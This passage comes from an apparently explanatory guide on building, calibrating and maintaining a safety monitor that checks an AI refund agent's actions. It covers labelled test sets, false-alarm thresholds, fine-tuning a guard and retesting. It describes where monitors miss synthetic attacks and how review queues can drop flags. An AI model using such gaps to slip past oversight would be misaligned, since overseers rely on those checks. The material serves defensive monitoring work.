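The held-out set is the more important evidence, because Anthropic could have fixed the attacks it had seen without making the monitor any better at catching others. If the monitor had also started with a 12% miss rate on the held-out set, the changes would have reduced it to about 8%, so the improvement doesn't seem to depend on the attacks Anthropic had seen. The 7% still describes synthetic attacks, which Anthropic says are more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. Anthropic doesn't give false alarm rates from before and after the changes, so we don't know whether they made the monitor wrongly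 block more work.

If Apollo had re-tested only the attacks that got through the first time, it would have seen the gains but not the lost 2%. The shop should therefore keep every case its monitor has caught and rerun all of them after each change.

### Collect and label real cases

The shop needs a set of ordinary conversations, to measure how often the monitor interferes, and a separate set of violations, to measure how many it catches. Trębacz and colleagues kept these sets separate when they tested Auto-review.

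The shop will have plenty of ordinary conversations but few real violations. It can look for violations in complaints, disputed payments and refunds that staff reversed. It shouldn't rely on an earlier monitor's flags, because they leave out the violations that monitor missed. The shop will probably still have to write most of its example violations itself.

Written cases can be too easy. If every violation in the test set used a "delete customer" tool that honest conversations never use, a monitor could get a perfect score from the tool's name alone. In AgentPolicyForge, the system by Shang and colleagues for building such tests, every violation uses a tool that the policy permits. They make each case as follows:

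1. They start with a rule that has blanks in it, such as a maximum amount for some operation, and fill the blanks with a real tool, one of its arguments and a number. The ten kinds of rule include amount limits, access only to one's own records, and approval above a certain amount.
2. A model writes a request intended to produce either a call that follows the rule or one that breaks it.
3. An agent that hasn't seen the policy receives the request and proposes a call.
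4. The software runs the call in a simulated application, which it can reset, and records what happens.
5. A program checks the call against the rule, and a model labels it separately. A person then reviews the model's label. The test includes only cases where the program reached a definite verdict and the person approved the label.

The label depends on what the agent proposed, not on what the request was meant to produce, because a request designed to cause a violation may lead to a harmless call. The finished test has 1,374 cases, half of them violations.

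The shop can do the same on a small scale by pairing every violation with a similar but harmless case. For example, it could pair two $150 refunds for one sofa with two $150 refunds for two different chairs. The tool, amounts and customer are the same in both cases, so the monitor has to identify what the refunds are for.

People will disagree about some cases, such as whether a customer who returns a table and its matching bench has one problem or two. Two members of staff should label each difficult case separately and write down their reasons. If they disagree because the policy is vague, the shop should fix the policy and label the case again. If they disagree even though the policy is clear, the case belongs in a separate disputed set, where the sensible verdict is often REVIEW. Deleting disputed cases would make the monitor look better than it is, because similar cases will keep coming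 up.

Even settled labels contain mistakes. METR (2025) expected about 6% of the labels in one part of its MALT dataset of agent transcripts to be wrong. In Shang and colleagues' training data, the program and the model disagreed on 191 of the 3,036 cases the program could decide, and in 180 of those, only the program found a violation. Nobody has resolved all of these disagreements, but a team that uses a model to label cases should check whether the model is too lenient.

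Finally, the shop should divide its cases into three groups: one for improving the policy, one for setting the threshold and one for a final test. It should keep all of a customer's conversations in the same group so that the final test doesn't contain near-copies of cases it has already used.

### Set the threshold

A monitor can give a suspicion score, for example from 0 to 100, instead of a verdict. The shop then needs a cutoff above which a refund waits for a member of staff. *Risk control* uses labelled cases to choose that cutoff. The operator sets a limit on one kind of error and the level of confidence required that the limit will hold, and the method finds the cutoff that catches the most harm within that limit.

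Suppose the shop wants at most 1% of harmless conversations to be held up, with 95% confidence:

1. It takes 1,000 harmless conversations that played no part in writing the policy.
2. It gives each conversation the highest score that any of its actions received, because one alarm is enough to delay the customer.
3. It lowers the cutoff as far as possible while no more than four of the 1,000 conversations score above it.

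The shop can allow at most four false alarms in 1,000 if it wants less than a 5% chance of wrongly concluding that the true rate is below 1%. With a true rate of exactly 1%, the chance of seeing four or fewer is about 2.9%, and the chance of five or fewer is about 6.6%. A limit of ten, or 1% of 1,000, would be too high because the shop would still see ten or fewer about half the time if the true rate were slightly above 1%.

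*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* describes this kind of guarantee and a weaker one, which keeps the false alarm rate within the limit on average over many possible sets of test cases. The weaker guarantee would allow nine false alarms here. It catches more harm, but any particular shop has a fair chance of ending up above 1%. The paper's formula for the stronger guarantee is slightly more cautious than the exact calculation above and would allow only three false alarms.

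The same arithmetic applies to recall. If a monitor really caught only 95% of violations, it would catch 59 out of 59 with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. A shop that tests 59 violations and sees no misses can therefore say with 95% confidence that recall is at least 95%. In general, the number of cases needed when there are no errors is:

cases = ln(1 − confidence) ÷ ln(1 − error limit), rounded up

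| What the shop wants to show, with 95% confidence | Cases needed | Errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| False alarm rate of at most 1% | 299 harmless | 0 |
| False alarm rate of at most 1% | 1,000 harmless | 4 |
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 harmful | 0 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 harmful | 0 |
| Recall of at least 95% | 93 harmful | 1 |

These cases have to be independent. A thousand tool calls from 200 conversations don't count as 1,000 cases, because errors within a conversation tend to occur together. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) had only 23 independent harmless cases for one test of an activation probe. That is too few to support even a 10% limit on the false-alarm rate, so the method set no threshold. Reporting that no threshold is justified is more useful than reporting zero false alarms out of 23.

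Wrong labels can lead the shop to set the cutoff too high. If six of the 1,000 "harmless" conversations are really violations and the monitor correctly flags them, they count as false alarms and exceed the four permitted. Someone should recheck the flagged conversations, mixed with unflagged ones so that the reviewer doesn't know which ones the monitor flagged and isn't tempted to excuse its mistakes.

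After using the harmless cases to set the cutoff, the operator uses the harmful cases to measure how many the monitor catches. The operator can instead choose a cutoff that keeps the miss rate within a limit and accept the resulting false alarm rate. One cutoff determines both rates, so the shop can't set them independently. For its refund agent, a limit of 100 delayed customers a month seems reasonable. A company that holds medical records might prefer to limit the miss rate.

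If the monitor misses too much at the permitted false alarm rate, its scores don't separate good cases from bad ones well enough, and no cutoff will help. One of the probes Gao tested gave a randomly chosen unsafe attempt a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. But it caught none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt when the cutoff was set for 5% false alarms.

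### When the guarantee no longer holds

Trying many cutoffs on one monitor's scores does no harm, because lowering the cutoff can only add alarms, which the method relies on. But trying many monitors makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. Suppose the shop writes ten versions of its policy, each with an actual false alarm rate of 1%, and keeps any version that raises four alarms or fewer. If their errors were independent, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be about 25%.

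The shop can fix this by picking a version using one set of cases and setting the threshold on another, which is why it divided its cases into groups. Or it can apply a stricter test to each version. With ten versions, it would divide the 5% risk by ten and allow only two false alarms per 1,000 instead of four.

The guarantee also assumes that future conversations resemble the ones in the test. After Christmas, many people ask for refunds on gifts from somebody else's order, and a monitor calibrated in October could flag a large share of these honest requests. Even within one benchmark, AgentDojo, Gao found that thresholds meant to give a 10% false alarm rate gave 18.7% to 20.0% on new test cases.

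A low overall false alarm rate can hide a high rate in one group of customers. If 5% of the shop's conversations are about gifts and the monitor wrongly stops 15% of those, they add only 0.75 percentage points to the overall rate, and the shop could still meet its 1% limit. The shop should therefore count false alarms separately for each group it cares about. To promise each group a 1% limit, it would need at least 299 harmless cases per group.

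### Fine-tune only if prompting falls short

Training a guard takes more work than editing a prompt, and an organization has to repeat some of that work when its rules change. Shang and colleagues reduced both missed attacks and false alarms in Qwen3-14B by changing the prompt, without training it as a guard. When the prompt asked for a plain verdict on each proposed call, the model missed 24.5% of the attacks and blocked 10.7% of the harmless cases. When the prompt also asked for the relevant rule, the evidence and a reason, it missed 19.6% and blocked 3.6%.

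They then trained the model for ten rounds. In each round, the system generated new cases as described above, and the training set mixed equal numbers of violations and harmless calls, including ones that the current guard had got wrong. The ten rounds used about 1,500 examples in total, some of them more than once. These are the results with the better prompt:

| | Before training | After training |
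|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed, familiar kinds of scenario | 19.6% | 8.2% |
| Harmless cases blocked, familiar kinds | 3.6% | 7.5% |
| Attacks missed, new kinds of scenario | 17.1% | 7.9% |
| Harmless cases blocked, new kinds | 2.0% | 5.9% |

Training more than halved the number of attacks the guard missed, but at least doubled the number of harmless cases it blocked. The guard became stricter, which explains part of the change. Before training, it often flagged a call for verification without blocking it. If the shop had blocked every flagged call, the untrained guard would have missed only 3.2% of attacks in familiar scenarios, but it would have blocked 14.6% of harmless cases.

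For a fairer comparison, suppose the shop applied the stricter rule to a random 36% of cases. The untrained guard would then block 7.5% of harmless cases, the same as the trained one, and miss about 14% of attacks. By this estimate, about half of the improvement came from being stricter, which the shop could have done without training the guard, and the other half came from distinguishing attacks from harmless cases more accurately.

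The value of this trade depends on how common violations are. If 20 of the shop's 10,000 monthly conversations contain a violation, the trained guard would catch about two more of them and delay about 390 more honest customers. The shop would need to raise the cutoff after training to get back within its 1% limit, which might undo much of the gain.

A larger model may be a better first step than training. After training, the 8B version of the same model still missed 21.1% of attacks in familiar scenarios and blocked 10.3% of harmless cases, while the untrained 14B version missed 19.6% and blocked 3.6%. Training also doesn't carry over well to unfamiliar tools. The trained 14B guard blocked 48% of harmless calls in a simulated environment it hadn't been trained for. A shop that trains a guard should therefore use cases built from its own refund and messaging tools.

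### Keep the monitor up to date

Once the monitor is running, the shop should log every action the monitor checks, along with the facts it received, the score it gave, the rule it applied and what happened next. For Auto-review, Trębacz and colleagues track how often the agent asks for permission, the approval and refusal rates, the added delay, how often users override a refusal, and which commands the monitor flags most. Garner Health's engineering manager told Vorwerck that letting everyone build their own workflows without such records would be "very dangerous".

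Overrides are the easiest source of new test cases. If staff approve nearly every email that the monitor blocks on its way to a new delivery company, the shop has probably forgotten to add that company to its list. To fix wrong refusals, Anthropic suggests adding destinations the agent needs regularly to the description of the environment and making exceptions for routine commands. For a one-off action, it suggests that the user state their intent and the agent try again.

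An override should be narrow in scope. In Codex, a user's override applies to one exact action and one retry, and the monitor still reviews that retry. The shop shouldn't treat overrides as correct labels without checking some of them, because busy staff may approve whatever they are shown.

Staff also have to read a random sample of the conversations the monitor allowed. If they read 300 a month and find no violations, the shop can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the allowed conversations contain one. Staff may also want to read the largest refunds and the cases just below the cutoff, where misses are more likely. They should count those separately, because a sample chosen for being suspicious can't be used to estimate the overall rate.

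The shop should repeat its tests whenever something changes:

- **The policy.** If the limit drops from $200 to $150, some old labels become wrong. Staff have to relabel those cases before using them again.
- **The tools.** If the agent can now issue gift cards, a limit built into the refund tool doesn't cover them. The shop needs a new permission rule and new test cases.
- **The monitor's model.** Apollo Research's *Evaluating LLM Calibration for Coding-Agent Monitoring* (2026) had 16 models score coding sessions for severity from 1 to 10, and found that some consistently judged more severely than others. A cutoff of 7 can therefore be strict with one model and lax with the next, so the shop has to set it again.
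- **The agent's model.** A new agent may make different mistakes, including some that the old test cases never covered.

Apollo Research expects outside testing to follow a similar pattern, with a new round whenever a developer releases a new version of its monitor or the agents become riskier.

Each of these tests should cover the whole process, not just the monitor. GovAI points out that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but not how often those flags reach a human reviewer. The two rates can differ because later filters can discard flags. The shop could have the same problem if its review queue releases any refund that nobody has looked at within a day, because a refund that the monitor correctly flagged could still be paid.
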